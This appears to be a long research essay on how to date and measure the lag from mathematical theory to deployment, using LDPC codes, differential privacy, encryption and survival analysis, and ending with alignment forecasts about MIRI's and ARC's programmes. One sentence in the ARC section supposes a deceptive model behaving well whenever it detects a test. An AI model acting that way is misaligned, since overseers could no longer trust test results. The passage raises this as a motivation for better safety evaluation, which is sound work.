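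That doesn't mean an attacker could do so. ε is an upper limit on the harm, and the Bureau divided its total among a great many statistics, each with a much smaller share. The noise may well have stopped real attacks that the guarantee doesn't rule out. If so, the protection came from the noise's practical effect and owed little to the theorem.

Requiring a minimum strength before a product counts would deal with the worst cases, but somebody has to choose the minimum, and a higher one is not always safer. Bernstein describes how the designers of SHA-3, a standard for producing short fingerprints of data, had to meet a security target far beyond any practical need. This made SHA-3 slower and delayed its use, which reduced security if people kept using something weaker. There is no comparable agreement on ε. If only releases with a total ε of 1 or less counted, the 2020 census would not qualify,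 and differential privacy would have no date for default use.

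## The same four theories measured between every pair of dates

Web encryption, differential privacy and lattice-based key exchange now have almost all the dates needed to measure them under every dating rule. Error-correcting codes still lack these dates. The low-density parity-check (LDPC) code, which every 5G phone uses, is a good example to measure.

### Dating low-density parity-check codes

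An LDPC code adds check bits to a message. Each check records whether a group of bits adds up to an even or an odd number. "Low density" means each check covers only a few bits, however long the message is. The receiver starts with a guess for every bit and an estimate of how reliable that guess is, then keeps using the checks to revise the guesses until they settle.

The first idea dates from 1960, when Robert Gallager introduced these codes in his doctoral thesis. According to his MIT biography, a short version appeared in a journal in January 1962, and the thesis came out as a book in 1963.

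LDPC codes, like lattice-based encryption, inherited their definition from earlier work, because Gallager was trying to approach the limit on reliable transmission that Shannon had set out in 1948. A historian could instead use Gallager's formal description of the codes as the definition, but it describes a method rather than the property the method should achieve.

Gallager also published a decoding method, but it was too complicated for the technology of the 1960s, according to MIT News (2010). Since an efficient construction has to suit the hardware of its time, the thesis doesn't count as one. *Channel Coding* (Costello and Forney, 2006) describes how David MacKay and Daniel Spielman independently rediscovered the codes in the mid-1990s. MacKay showed that codes of 1,000 to 10,000 bits came close to Shannon's limit in practice. Spielman designed related codes whose encoding and decoding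 times grow only in proportion to message length. If this work needs a single date, 1995 is reasonable.

Someone who wanted a decoder cheap enough for a television receiver might choose 2003, when engineers designing DVB-S2, a new satellite broadcasting system, compared seven proposed codes. Morello and Mignone (2004) report that the LDPC design came closest to Shannon's limit among decoders that fitted on 14 square millimetres of silicon.

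ETSI's *Digital Video Broadcasting (DVB); Second generation framing structure, channel coding and modulation* (2005), the specification for DVB-S2, gives 18 March 2005 as its adoption date. The American broadcaster DIRECTV had demonstrated the system that January and planned to use it for customers later in the year, according to TV Technology's *DIRECTV demonstrates advanced video compression, satellite coding*. The first product and the standard can therefore both be dated to 2005.

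The first product may have come up to seven years earlier if we count software from Digital Fountain, a company started in 1998. Byers, Luby and Mitzenmacher (2019) write in *A Digital Fountain Retrospective* that the company sold software based on close relatives of LDPC codes to replace data packets lost in transit.

The best candidate for default use is 5G. 3GPP, the consortium that writes mobile network standards, approved the first 5G radio specifications in December 2017, according to *First NR specs & 5G system progress* (2018), and completed the set in June 2018. *Channel Coding Toward 6G* (Rowshan, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) dates the first 5G networks to 2018. 5G phones use LDPC codes for data in both directions, according to *Demystifying 5G Polar and LDPC Codes* (2025), and their owners don't have to choose them. LDPC codes are the default within 5G, as differential privacy was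 within the census. Most people in 2018 still had 4G phones, which use turbo codes, a rival type, so a count based on the share of all phone users would end later.

### All nine lags

Some of the other dates also require a choice. For web encryption, the table measures from the public work of 1976 to 2016, when encrypted pages passed half of page loads. The longest lag is therefore 40 years, rather than the 56 between Ellis's report and Chrome's 2026 warning. For consistency, the default date for lattice-based key exchange is also based on traffic. For differential privacy, the table uses Dalenius's 1977 goal as the first idea, rather than Warner's 1965 survey method.

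| Event | Web encryption | Differential privacy | LDPC codes | Lattice key exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First idea | 1976 | 1977 | 1960 | 1996 |
| Correct definition | 1982 | 2006 | 1948 | 1982 |
| Efficient construction | 1977 | 2006 | 1995 | 2010 |
| First product | 1995 | 2008 | 2005 | 2022 |
| Standard | 1999 | None by 2026 | 2005 | 2024 |
| Default use | 2016 | 2021 | 2018 | 2025 |

The table below gives the lag in years from each start date to each end date. A plus sign marks a lag that was still growing in 2026 because differential privacy had no standard. The last column gives the difference between the longest and shortest lags in each row.

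| Dating rule | Web encryption | Differential privacy | LDPC codes | Lattice key exchange | Median | Slowest minus fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First idea to first product | 19 | 31 | 45 | 26 | 28.5 | 26 |
| First idea to standard | 23 | 49+ | 45 | 28 | 36.5 | 26+ |
| First idea to default use | 40 | 44 | 58 | 29 | 42 | 29 |
| Definition to first product | 13 | 2 | 57 | 40 | 26.5 | 55 |
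| Definition to standard | 17 | 20+ | 57 | 42 | 31 to 49.5 | 40+ |
| Definition to default use | 34 | 15 | 70 | 43 | 38.5 | 55 |
| Construction to first product | 18 | 2 | 10 | 12 | 11 | 16 |
| Construction to standard | 22 | 20+ | 10 | 14 | 17 to 18 | 12+ |
| Construction to default use | 39 | 15 | 23 | 15 | 19 | 24 |

With four theories, the median is the average of the two middle lags, so it can be known exactly even when one case is unfinished. From first idea to standard, the middle lags are 28 and 45 years. Differential privacy has already taken longer than both, so the median will stay at 36.5 years however long it takes. From definition to standard, differential privacy's lag could still turn out to be the second shortest, third shortest or longest, so the median is only known to lie between 31 and 49.5 years.

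The exact medians for the same four theories range from 11 to 42 years, depending on which dates are used. The median from construction to standard is 17 to 18 years, which is close to the 17-year figures from medicine and software but does not confirm them. None of these medians shows how long mathematical theories usually take to be deployed. Four theories would be too few even if they had been drawn at random, and these four were chosen because they reached users and left good records.

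### Does the rule or the theory matter more?

For any one theory, the gap between the longest and shortest lags is the gap between its earliest and latest start dates plus the gap between its earliest and latest end dates:

| Theory | Shortest lag | Longest lag | Ratio | Years added by the start | Years added by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web encryption | 13 | 40 | 3.1 | 6 | 21 |
| Differential privacy | 2 | 49+ | 24.5+ | 29 | 18+ |
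| LDPC codes | 10 | 70 | 7.0 | 47 | 13 |
| Lattice key exchange | 12 | 43 | 3.6 | 28 | 3 |

The ratio for differential privacy is large mainly because its shortest lag is so short. If its first product had come one year later, the ratio would have fallen from 24.5 to about 16, but the difference in years would have barely changed. Differences in years are therefore a better basis for comparing the theories.

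The choice of start date affects the measured lag more than the choice of end date for every theory except web encryption. Web encryption's idea, definition and construction all arrived within six years, but getting from the first product to half of page loads took 21 years. The choice of end date hardly matters for lattice-based key exchange, whose three end dates fall within three years.

Changing the rule shifts a single theory's lag by 27 to 60 years, or 41 on average. Under a single rule, the fastest and slowest theories differ by 12 to 55 years, or 31 on average. By these averages, the lag depends more on the rule than on the theory. Both averages count differential privacy's missing standard as if it had arrived in 2026.

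The comparison is slightly unfair, though, because nine numbers tend to have a wider range than four. Comparing pairs of lags is fairer. Two lags for the same theory under different rules differ by an average of 17.9 years, and two lags for different theories under the same rule differ by an average of 17.6, so in a typical comparison the rule matters about as much as the theory. If somebody reports that one theory took 18 years longer than another without giving the dating rules, the difference could come entirely from the rules.

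How much the four theories differ also depends on the start date. Their lags look fairly similar when measured from the efficient construction, with 12 to 24 years between the fastest and slowest. That gap grows to 40 to 55 years when the lags are measured from the definition, largely because the definitions for LDPC codes and lattice methods came from older fields, so their lags include years before anyone had thought of these methods.

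The inherited definition date for LDPC codes is the most debatable date in the table. Using Gallager's 1960 thesis instead would cut the longest LDPC lag from 70 years to 58. The average difference would fall to about 17 years between pairs of rules and 16 between pairs of theories, still nearly equal. The order of the theories would stay the same under every rule.

### Fast and slow theories change places

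A ranking might survive even if the lags themselves do not, since a theory that is slow under one rule could be slow under all of them. In fact, every one of the six possible pairs swaps places under some change of rule:

| Pair | A rule that makes the first faster | A rule that makes the second faster |
|---|---|---|
| Web encryption and differential privacy | First idea to first product (19 against 31) | Construction to default use (39 against 15) |
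| Web encryption and lattice key exchange | Definition to first product (13 against 40) | Construction to default use (39 against 15) |
| Differential privacy and lattice key exchange | Definition to first product (2 against 40) | First idea to default use (44 against 29) |
| Web encryption and LDPC codes | First idea to first product (19 against 45) | Construction to first product (18 against 10) |
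| Differential privacy and LDPC codes | First idea to first product (31 against 45) | Construction to standard (20+ against 10) |
| LDPC codes and lattice key exchange | Construction to standard (10 against 14) | First idea to first product (45 against 26) |

Web encryption changes rank the most. It has the shortest lag of the four under three rules, but the longest completed lag under all three rules that start at the construction.

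The swaps in the top three rows would be hard to remove by choosing different dates, but the other three are weaker. Web encryption falls behind LDPC codes only because its construction date is 1977, when RSA appeared. If the construction must meet the formal definition of security, the date becomes 1994 and web encryption is faster under all nine rules. The swap between differential privacy and LDPC codes depends entirely on the missing standard. Differential privacy is faster under every rule that ends at a first product or default use. LDPC codes are faster than lattice methods under two rules, by just two to four years, and that difference would disappear if the lattice construction were Kyber in 2017 instead of the ring version in 2010.

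Part of the ranking does hold, since LDPC codes are slower than both web encryption and lattice-based key exchange under all six rules that start at the idea or the definition. It would be fair to call LDPC codes slow to develop, with the qualification that they moved quickly once they had an efficient construction.

### Where LDPC codes spent 58 years

A count from Gallager's thesis to 5G gives 58 years. Dividing that total at each well-dated event shows that more than half of it belongs to a single stage:

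| Stage | Dates | Years | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | 1960 to 1963 | 3 | Gallager's book |
| Neglect | 1963 to 1993 | 30 | The invention of turbo codes |
| Rediscovery | 1993 to 1995 | 2 | MacKay's and Spielman's work |
| Entry into a broadcasting system | 1995 to 2003 | 8 | The DVB-S2 competition |
| Formal approval | 2003 to 2005 | 2 | ETSI's adoption of the standard |
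| Spread to phones | 2005 to 2018 | 13 | The first 5G standard |

A rival invention ended the 30 years of neglect. In 1993 Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima presented turbo codes, which came close to Shannon's limit with a modest amount of decoding computation. Their decoder also improved its estimates over many rounds. Many experts assumed the result was a mistake, but other laboratories confirmed it within a year. Researchers trying to understand why turbo codes worked then found that Gallager's codes could do at least as well. Costello and Forney note that the rediscoverers had backgrounds in computer science and physics instead of coding theory.

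Inadequate hardware explains part of the wait. Costello and Forney consider the codes far too complex for the technology of the 1960s and 1970s, but find it harder to explain why coding theorists kept ignoring them until the mid-1990s. If the hardware was inadequate until about 1980, it accounts for roughly 17 of the 30 years and leaves 13 that better-informed researchers might have avoided. That split is rough, because no one built a decoder in 1980 to test whether it was practical.

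Some evidence suggests that the later years of the delay were avoidable. In 1981 Michael Tanner published a general theory of such codes and pointed out that their decoders would suit chips that do many simple operations at once. Coding theorists largely forgot that paper too, until Niclas Wiberg found it while finishing a doctoral thesis in 1995. Competition probably contributed to the neglect. *Demystifying 5G Polar and LDPC Codes* suggests that work on concatenated codes, which combine two simpler codes, overshadowed Gallager's.

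Gallager had not been sure that the codes were good enough to pursue. He told MIT News that he had proved they could reach Shannon's limit if they were complicated enough, but that "you would probably never decode it". The strongest evidence that simpler versions came close to the limit was MacKay's, from running the decoder many times. Slow computers may therefore have delayed both the use of the codes and the discovery that they were worth using.

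LDPC codes reached phones 13 years after they reached satellite television because a phone can't switch to a different code unless the network switches too. Rowshan and colleagues observe that mobile networks have changed generation about once a decade. Both 3G and 4G used turbo codes, so phones couldn't switch to LDPC codes until 5G.

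## Theories that were never deployed

Low-density parity-check codes had no practical method for 35 years and are now used in every 5G phone. A list of deployed theories compiled in 1990 would have left them out, along with every theory that will never be used.

Leaving out theories that never reach practice causes survivorship bias, which makes a new theory look more likely to be deployed than it is. If a study also leaves out theories that will be deployed but have not been yet, the sample is right-truncated. It lacks the slowest successes, so the measured lags are too short.

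Suppose mathematicians publish 100 theories in the same year. Engineers deploy 20 of them after 10 years and another 20 after 30 years, and nobody ever deploys the other 60. The results of a survey then depend on when it takes place:

| Year of survey | Theories deployed so far | Their mean lag | Chance that a theory still unused will ever be deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | None | 40% |
| 20 | 20 | 10 years | 25% |
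| 40 | 40 | 20 years | 0% |

At year 20 the survey includes only the theories that were deployed quickly, so the mean lag is half its eventual value. At year 40 the mean is correct for theories that are deployed, but a prediction that a new theory will take 20 years would usually be wrong, because 60% are never deployed. The last column counts the theories that the survey omits. Of the 80 still unused at year 20, 20 will be deployed, so each has a 25% chance of deployment.

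### Correcting for the missing slow cases

Epidemiologists have studied right truncation for decades. *On a simple estimation of the proportional odds model under right truncation* gives the example of people who caught HIV from blood transfusions. Researchers wanted to know how long AIDS took to develop, but they could identify only patients who had become ill before the study ended, so their sample contained too many short delays.

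The effect has a simple formula. Let *s* be the year a theory started, *T* the year of the survey and *l* the theory's lag. The survey can include the theory only if its lag is at most *T* − *s* years. Let *f*(*l*) be the share of all theories, used or not, that have lag *l*, and let *F*(*x*) be the share with a lag of *x* years or less. Among the theories from year *s* that appear in the survey, the share with lag *l* is

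*f*(*l*) ÷ *F*(*T* − *s*)

for lags up to *T* − *s*, and zero for longer ones. If time is continuous, *f* is a probability density instead of a share. In the example, *f*(10) and *f*(30) are both 0.2. At year 20, *F*(20) is 0.2, so 10-year lags make up 0.2 ÷ 0.2 = 100% of the survey. At year 40, *F*(40) is 0.4, so each lag makes up half.

The correction for truncation can be large. *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* (Overton, Stage and colleagues, 2020) used 65 early cases to estimate the mean time from COVID-19 infection to symptoms. The estimate was 3.49 days without the correction and 4.69 days with it. A later set of 162 cases gave a corrected mean of 4.84 days, which suggests that the first correction was about right. epinowcast's *Guide to the statistical models implemented in epidist* reports that uncorrected means were more than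 30% too short in some plausible simulated outbreaks.

No correction of this kind can show how many theories are never deployed. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021) explain why in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*. Suppose the example had 960 failures instead of 60, making 1,000 theories in total. Then *f*(10) and *F*(20) would both fall from 0.2 to 0.02, and their ratio would still be 1, so the survey would look the same whether 60% or 96% of theories failed.

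Assuming a particular shape for the distribution of lags produces an estimate, but Seaman and colleagues warn that a good fit to the visible lags is no evidence about the longer ones. They note that some COVID-19 patients may survive for a long time on ventilators, which would create a second group of much longer delays. The theories with 30-year lags in the example are such a group.

### Keeping the unused theories in the data

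The better approach is to list theories when they start and keep the unused ones in the data as censored cases. A theory unused after 25 years, for example, must have a lag of more than 25 years. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) points out that dropping censored cases is equivalent to truncating the data. Researchers who build a careful list but average only the finished lags therefore repeat the original error.

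A survival curve uses both kinds of case. It shows *S*(*t*), the share of theories still unused *t* years after they started. The usual estimate, the Kaplan–Meier method, multiplies together one factor for each lag *tᵢ*, up to *t*, at which a deployment happened:

*S*(*t*) = product of (1 − *dᵢ* ÷ *nᵢ*)

Here *dᵢ* is the number of theories deployed at lag *tᵢ*, and *nᵢ* is the number still unused and under observation just before *tᵢ*.

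Suppose a second group of 100 theories with the same prospects starts 20 years after the first, and the study ends in year 40. At a lag of 10 years, engineers have deployed 40 of the 200 theories, so the first factor is 1 − 40 ÷ 200 = 0.8. Only the older group has reached a lag of 30 years, when engineers deployed 20 of its 80 remaining theories, so the second factor is 1 − 20 ÷ 80 = 0.75. The product is 0.6, the correct share of theories that are never deployed. Dividing the 60 deployments by all 200 theories would wrongly put that share at 70%.

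The method assumes that the newer theories will do as well as the older ones did. That may be wrong if, for example, AI has made it much quicker to turn a theory into software.

An ordinary survival model also treats every theory as certain to be deployed eventually. A cure model drops this assumption. Statisticians developed such models for cancer patients, some of whom never relapse, and *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) credits the standard version to Boag in 1949 and to Berkson and Gage in 1952. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, write it as

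*S*(*t*) = (1 − *p*) + *p* · *S*ᵤ(*t*)

For theories, *p* is the share that will eventually be deployed, and *S*ᵤ(*t*) is the share of those still unused after *t* years. The "cured" share, 1 − *p*, is never deployed. The chance that a theory unused after *t* years will still be deployed is *p* · *S*ᵤ(*t*) ÷ *S*(*t*). At year 20 of the example, *p* is 0.4, *S*ᵤ(20) is 0.5 and *S*(20) is 0.8, which gives 0.4 × 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 25%, as before.

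It is hard to know when to stop observing theories that have not been deployed. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues explain that a study must last longer than the longest delay among the cases that will eventually have the event. Otherwise, analysts cannot distinguish cases that will never have the event from those that have not had it yet. Analysts often assume they have waited long enough if the survival curve ends in a long flat stretch, but *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024) warns that judging this by eye can overstate the share of cases that will never have the event.

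In the worked example, researchers who stopped at year 29 would have seen no deployments in the previous 19 years and concluded that 80% of theories fail, when the true share is 60%. Formal tests would not help, because nothing in the data up to then suggests that 20 more deployments will come in year 30. For example, Maller and Zhou's test, which compares the length of the quiet period at the end with the timing of the events before it, would indicate that the study had lasted long enough.

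Doctors typically consider people who survive acute myeloid leukaemia for five years to be cured, and this outside knowledge makes a flat survival curve after seven years believable. Even so, when researchers applied cure models to six cancer trials at two follow-up times, the estimates of average survival sometimes changed substantially, in no predictable direction. Nobody has comparable knowledge about mathematics, where interest in Gallager's codes revived after 30 years of neglect.

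### What happened to 101 promising papers

Medicine has a good example of a forward cohort. For *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003), Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis searched six leading journals, including *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, for papers from 1979 to 1983 that clearly promised a new treatment or way to prevent disease. They found 101 and followed each one to October 2002, 19 to 23 years after publication.

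| Stage reached by October 2002 | Number | Share of the 101 | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promising paper | 101 | 100% | |
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 | 27% | 27% |
| At least one trial with a favourable result | 19 | 19% | 70% |
| Licensed for clinical use | 5 | 5% | 26% |
| Extensively used for the licensed purpose | 1 | 1% | 20% |

A history of the one widely used treatment could describe a reasonable lag and a successful outcome without mentioning that 100 similar promises had not got as far. The same first author's 2008 study of famous treatments could not reveal such cases because it included only treatments that had already succeeded.

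The 5% is uncertain because it is based on only five licensed treatments. If the papers were a random sample from a larger group, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. The 5% also covers only about 20 years, and some of the other 96 may have been licensed since.

Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues found evidence against many late successes. If nobody had published a study in humans within 10 to 12 years, one was unlikely to appear later. This rule could help funders decide when to write off old promises, but the researchers could check it for only about another decade, so they cannot rule out a revival after 30 years. Funders applying the rule to LDPC codes would have written them off in the early 1970s.

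Most of the 101 promises were not shown to be wrong. Eight had trials but no favourable result, and 74 had no published randomised trial. Some of those 74 may have failed in earlier tests, since researchers often leave negative results unpublished. Others may have been good ideas that nobody pursued. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* describes a study of 1,026 stroke treatments. Those that went on to human testing had worked about as well in animals as those that did not. If that is typical, a treatment's failure to advance is weak evidence that it was bad.

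Company involvement was the best predictor of progress. Papers with an author from industry reached human testing about eight times as fast (95% confidence interval 3 to 19). Ioannidis (2004), in *Materializing research promises*, suggests that companies mostly develop research they have been part of from the start and rarely pick up independent work. Companies may instead join projects that are already close to a product. The study cannot separate these explanations because it did not assign industry partners at random. Ioannidis also suggests that one reason for the low overall success rate is that basic scientists had often promised too much too early.

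The cohort is a limited guide to mathematics because its papers came from biology and had to promise a medical use, which many theorists do not do. A new drug must also pass trials and get a licence, which software usually does not need. The same method could be used to study cryptography, but the 5% figure should not be assumed to apply there.

### A cryptographic cohort of 69 designs

The closest equivalent in cryptography is NIST's competition to find encryption and signature methods that could resist quantum computers. In 2017, NIST published 69 complete submissions, before anyone knew which would survive. Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, counted how many had been broken by November 2023.

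Bernstein called a submission broken if somebody had publicly shown that its smallest proposed version was easier to break than the AES-128 cipher. He counted unclear cases as unbroken, so the true failure rate may be higher.

| Group | Submissions | Known to be broken | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All first-round submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Not broken during the first round | 48 | 12 | 25% |
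| Selected by NIST for the second round | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Not broken, but not selected | 20 | 2 | 10% |

Attackers broke 21 of the 69 candidates during the first round, which lasted about a year. That is 30%, close to the third that Bernstein had estimated from an earlier competition with 15 entries. The next 12 breaks took almost five years. The risk of a break falls over time but does not disappear. Researchers broke SIKE, one of the most advanced candidates, within weeks of NIST choosing it for a fourth round, and one attack took about ten minutes on a single processor core.

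The date of a count affects its result, much as it does in a survey of lags. NIST selected only submissions that nobody had yet broken, so a count made on the day of selection would have shown no failures. They appeared only as attackers continued to work.

NIST's selections also did worse than the submissions it rejected. Bernstein calculated that choosing 28 of the 48 at random would produce a result this bad less than 1% of the time. His calculation treats each break as independent, but the selections included four submissions based on similar mathematics, and one line of attack broke them all. Counting those four as one reduces the failure rate from 10 in 28 (36%) to 7 in 25 (28%). Bernstein suggests that NIST may have favoured speed over security, or that its selections attracted more attackers. He helped to design several of the submissions, so he was not neutral, but he published his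 data and the reasons for each classification.

These numbers measure how often designs fail, which is different from how often theories go unused. NIST based its first three standards on Kyber, Dilithium and SPHINCS+, and has also chosen Falcon and HQC for standardisation. It has therefore selected five of the 69 submissions, although 36 were unbroken when Bernstein counted. Most of those 36 lost to a competitor or were similar to one that NIST preferred. OpenSSH adopted NTRU Prime as part of its default in 2022 even though NIST never selected it.

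There are other reasons not to treat the competition as a sample of theories. Every entry was already a complete design with software, so the cohort excludes ideas that never became a construction. Many entries were variations on the same few theories, so 69 submissions provide much less evidence than 69 independent theories would. All of them competed for two uses, encryption and signatures, and NIST wanted only a few winners. Theories don't normally face a fixed number of rivals or a committee decision on a set date.

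A theory can survive a broken submission. The signature scheme Picnic was broken in the first round, but its designers repaired it and NIST admitted the new version to the second. Bernstein counts the original as broken, which is right for his purpose but would be misleading in a count of failed theories.

### Failed, replaced or still waiting

SIKE is the strongest candidate for a failure. It relied on secret isogenies, which are maps between elliptic curves, and attackers broke it using extra information that it had to publish about those maps. No key size would have made it both practical and safe. But other isogeny-based methods do not publish that information, so the attack left those uses of the theory open.

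Google tried NewHope, a ring-based lattice method, in Chrome in 2016. NIST dropped it from its competition in 2020, although nobody had broken it. *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), on Bernstein's cr.yp.to blog, explains that NewHope's successor, Kyber, used a less regular type of lattice because attacks on the most structured ones were improving. A survival curve would still show NewHope as censored, although its chance of deployment is close to zero now that Kyber does the same job.

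A few products have used McEliece encryption, but it has yet to be standardized or adopted as a default. Robert McEliece proposed it in 1978, a year after RSA. It encodes a message with an error-correcting code and adds deliberate errors, and only the recipient knows the structure needed to remove them. Its main drawback is the size of the public key. Classic McEliece, the modern version, needs about 524 kilobytes at a security level where Kyber needs 1.2. In April 2025, 47 years after the original paper, Kyber was still the only post-quantum encryption method NIST offered, according to a complaint on the cr.yp.to blog.

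One could reasonably say instead that RSA replaced McEliece in the 1970s and lattices replaced it again in the 2010s. The argument for "waiting" is that its position could improve quickly if somebody found a serious attack on lattices, because users would need an alternative and a method that has survived since 1978 would be attractive. Its chance of deployment therefore depends partly on what happens to its rivals, which a simple cure model leaves out.

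The reasons people give for not using a theory also need checking. In 2021 the operators of the internet's root name servers, the computers at the top of its address system, declined to encrypt their traffic for the time being, mainly because of performance, they said. Bernstein estimated that an average server handled about 7,000 requests a second, while a cheap processor from 2015 could perform more than 125,000 of the key exchanges needed for encryption in the same time, so encryption would have taken less than 6% of the processor's time. On those figures, the theory was efficient enough years earlier, and the delay had another cause.

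### Unused theories can shape the ones people use

Some researchers would object that this way of counting is unfair to unused theories, which can contribute to later work. Kyber grew directly out of NewHope, and the proof that Dalenius's privacy goal was impossible helped lead Dwork to differential privacy.

Craig Gentry's 2009 method for computing on encrypted data is a more extreme case. It showed that such computation was possible, but the method itself was never widely used. According to the cr.yp.to blog, other papers have cited it more than 14,000 times, yet a quantum computer could break its standard form. Later methods rely on different lattice problems, and Apple began using one of them in iPhones in 2024.

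Theory can also influence practice without anyone noticing. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) argues that engineers now use ideas from theoretical computer science as instinctively as a cashier uses arithmetic, without thinking about where they came from. A search for products based on those ideas would miss most of this influence.

Funders should take this objection seriously, because an undeployed theory isn't necessarily worthless. But it is a weaker reason to change the measured lag. If NewHope and Kyber both counted as deployed, one deployment would be counted as two successes. It would be better to record NewHope as part of the history of lattice-based key exchange, which has a deployment date, and as unused when the question is about that particular design.

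Claims of influence are also subject to survivorship bias. Historians trace NewHope's influence because Kyber succeeded. They rarely trace the influence of one forgotten theory on another, so the examples they record make unused work look more productive than it usually is.

### Are lags getting shorter?

The lags of the four theories measured earlier seem to have shortened over time. In order of their efficient constructions, they took this long to reach a first product:

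| Theory | Efficient construction | Years to first product | Longest lag that could be seen by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web encryption | 1977 | 18 | 49 |
| LDPC codes | 1995 | 10 | 31 |
| Differential privacy | 2006 | 2 | 20 |
| Lattice key exchange | 2010 | 12 | 16 |

The two older theories took 14 years on average and the two newer ones took 7. But a theory with a 2010 construction and an 18-year lag would not have a first product until 2028, so it could not be in the table. A fairer comparison applies the same 16-year limit to all four theories. This excludes web encryption and leaves lags of 10, 2 and 12 years, which show no clear trend.

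In the example with two groups of theories, this effect makes lags seem to halve, although both groups have identical prospects. In year 40, the deployed theories have a mean lag of 20 years in the older group and 10 years in the newer one. Comparing the share deployed within 20 years of starting removes the illusion, because that share is 20% for both groups. Potter's inventions were all successes, so they would need a similar check before any narrowing of their gaps over time could be counted as progress.

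Grouping theories by the year of deployment avoids truncation but introduces another bias. As epinowcast shows for epidemics, the delays seen among events that finish in a given year depend on how many cases started in each earlier year. Suppose half of successful theories take 10 years and half take 30, and the number of new theories doubles every decade. This year's 30-year successes come from a group a quarter the size of the one that produced the 10-year successes. The quick theories therefore make up 80% of this year's deployments, and the mean lag is

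0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14 years

instead of 20. Steady growth would keep the figure at 14, but a field that had only recently started to grow would see its average fall from 20 towards 14 without any theory moving faster.

Some acceleration may still be real. Lattice-based key exchange went from its standard to majority use much faster than web encryption did, and truncation cannot explain the difference because both had reached majority use by 2026. The choice of cases might explain it, since starting from IEEE's little-used 2008 standard instead would make the same family of mathematics look slow.

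## What these choices do to forecasts for alignment theory

People who argue about whether alignment theory can be ready in time often appeal to the history of other theories. In the 2013 essay that used Pearl's work on causality as its model, MIRI argued that the slow stage is turning philosophy into mathematics without leaving something out. It said people are much worse at this than at turning mathematics into engineering, which they do fairly well. By its account, researchers had mostly formalised superrationality, Douglas Hofstadter's idea that players who know they reason alike should cooperate, but had formalised only toy versions of two parts of the problem of how AI systems can rewrite their own code while keeping their goals.

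If MIRI is right, most of the lag for alignment theory will fall between the first idea and the correct definition. Evidence from the four theories measured earlier is mixed. Differential privacy took 29 years to get from the first idea to its definition, and no time to get from there to an efficient method. LDPC codes had a definition from the start, but a practical decoder took another 35 years. Alignment theorists have no equivalent of Shannon's limit to build on, so differential privacy is probably the closer precedent, although neither may resemble alignment much.

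### The argument over MIRI's own programme

In its main research programme, highly reliable agent design, MIRI sought complete and principled descriptions of how an AI system should reason and make decisions. The programme's supporters thought that designers without such a description would make many mistakes, and that even small mistakes in a very capable system could be catastrophic.

In 2017, the head of technical AI safety work at one of MIRI's funders estimated the chance that a mature version of MIRI's programme would significantly help researchers build aligned systems. The estimate was about 20% if the researchers had done little other alignment research, and about 10% after allowing for that other research.

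Part of the case was that the funder could not find anyone who had ever used a complete set of axioms for reasoning to predict or fix a problem in a real AI system. The nearest examples were Solomonoff induction and AIXI, an idealised agent built on it. Two accomplished machine learning researchers said AIXI had inspired their work, but MIRI was claiming much more than inspiration for its programme.

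How much this lack of precedent matters depends on the deadline. AIXI had no practical use in 2017, when it was about 17 years old, but neither did LDPC codes at that age. Seventeen years without practical use is therefore weak evidence that such theories will never be useful, but better evidence that a new one won't be useful within five years. The examples supporters could cite from basic science, such as Maxwell, Einstein and Turing, overstate the chance of success because they include only people whose theories worked.

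MIRI later put much of its own time into other approaches. A staff member said the biggest reason was shorter timelines to advanced AI, which might not leave enough time to finish the core of the older work. The staff member still thought progress on that work would be useful. They said its aim was to become less confused about optimisation and decision-making, so that researchers could recognise better designs, and disputed that MIRI had been trying to write down a perfectly aligned AI from scratch.

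That aim is reasonable, but it leaves the programme without an end event. If it succeeded, designers would make better decisions, but their systems would contain no trace of the theory. No one could date a first product or show that the theory had failed to produce one. A forecast needs a narrower target, such as the year when a named method will help someone decide whether a model is safe to release.

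### ARC has an idea but no settled definition

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, wants to estimate how often a model will do something catastrophic by analysing its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The usual method is to run the model on many inputs and count the failures. If a failure occurs on one input in a million, 100,000 random tests have about a 90% chance of missing it. A deceptive model might also behave well whenever it detects signs of a test.

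ARC has worked on versions of this idea since about 2022, under the name "heuristic explanations". In *Competing with sampling* (November 2025), Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues introduced the matching sampling principle, which they called a "semi-formalization" of the belief behind the agenda. It holds that for any type of network and any level of precision, some "mechanistic" method can estimate a network's average output at least as well as random sampling, on average across random networks of that type.

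Winer (2026) admits in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. For example, a researcher who finds that a model makes few errors on 100 random inputs is not allowed to conclude that it makes few errors on average. The rule also applies to every part of the model and to anything complicated the researcher builds from those parts. It conveys the intention well enough, but a computer could not use it to check whether a method is mechanistic.

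ARC tried to replace the word with something a computer could check. If an estimate comes from averaging *n* random samples, its expected squared error is σ²/*n*, where σ² measures how much the outputs vary. Adding up the errors for every sample size from 1 to *N* gives

σ² × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*)

This total keeps growing as *N* increases, from about 14σ² at a million samples to about 28σ² at a trillion. ARC conjectured that there is always a mechanistic method whose total stays finite, which would make it slightly better than sampling. Researchers could then have searched for methods with a finite total and hoped that these would be mechanistic.

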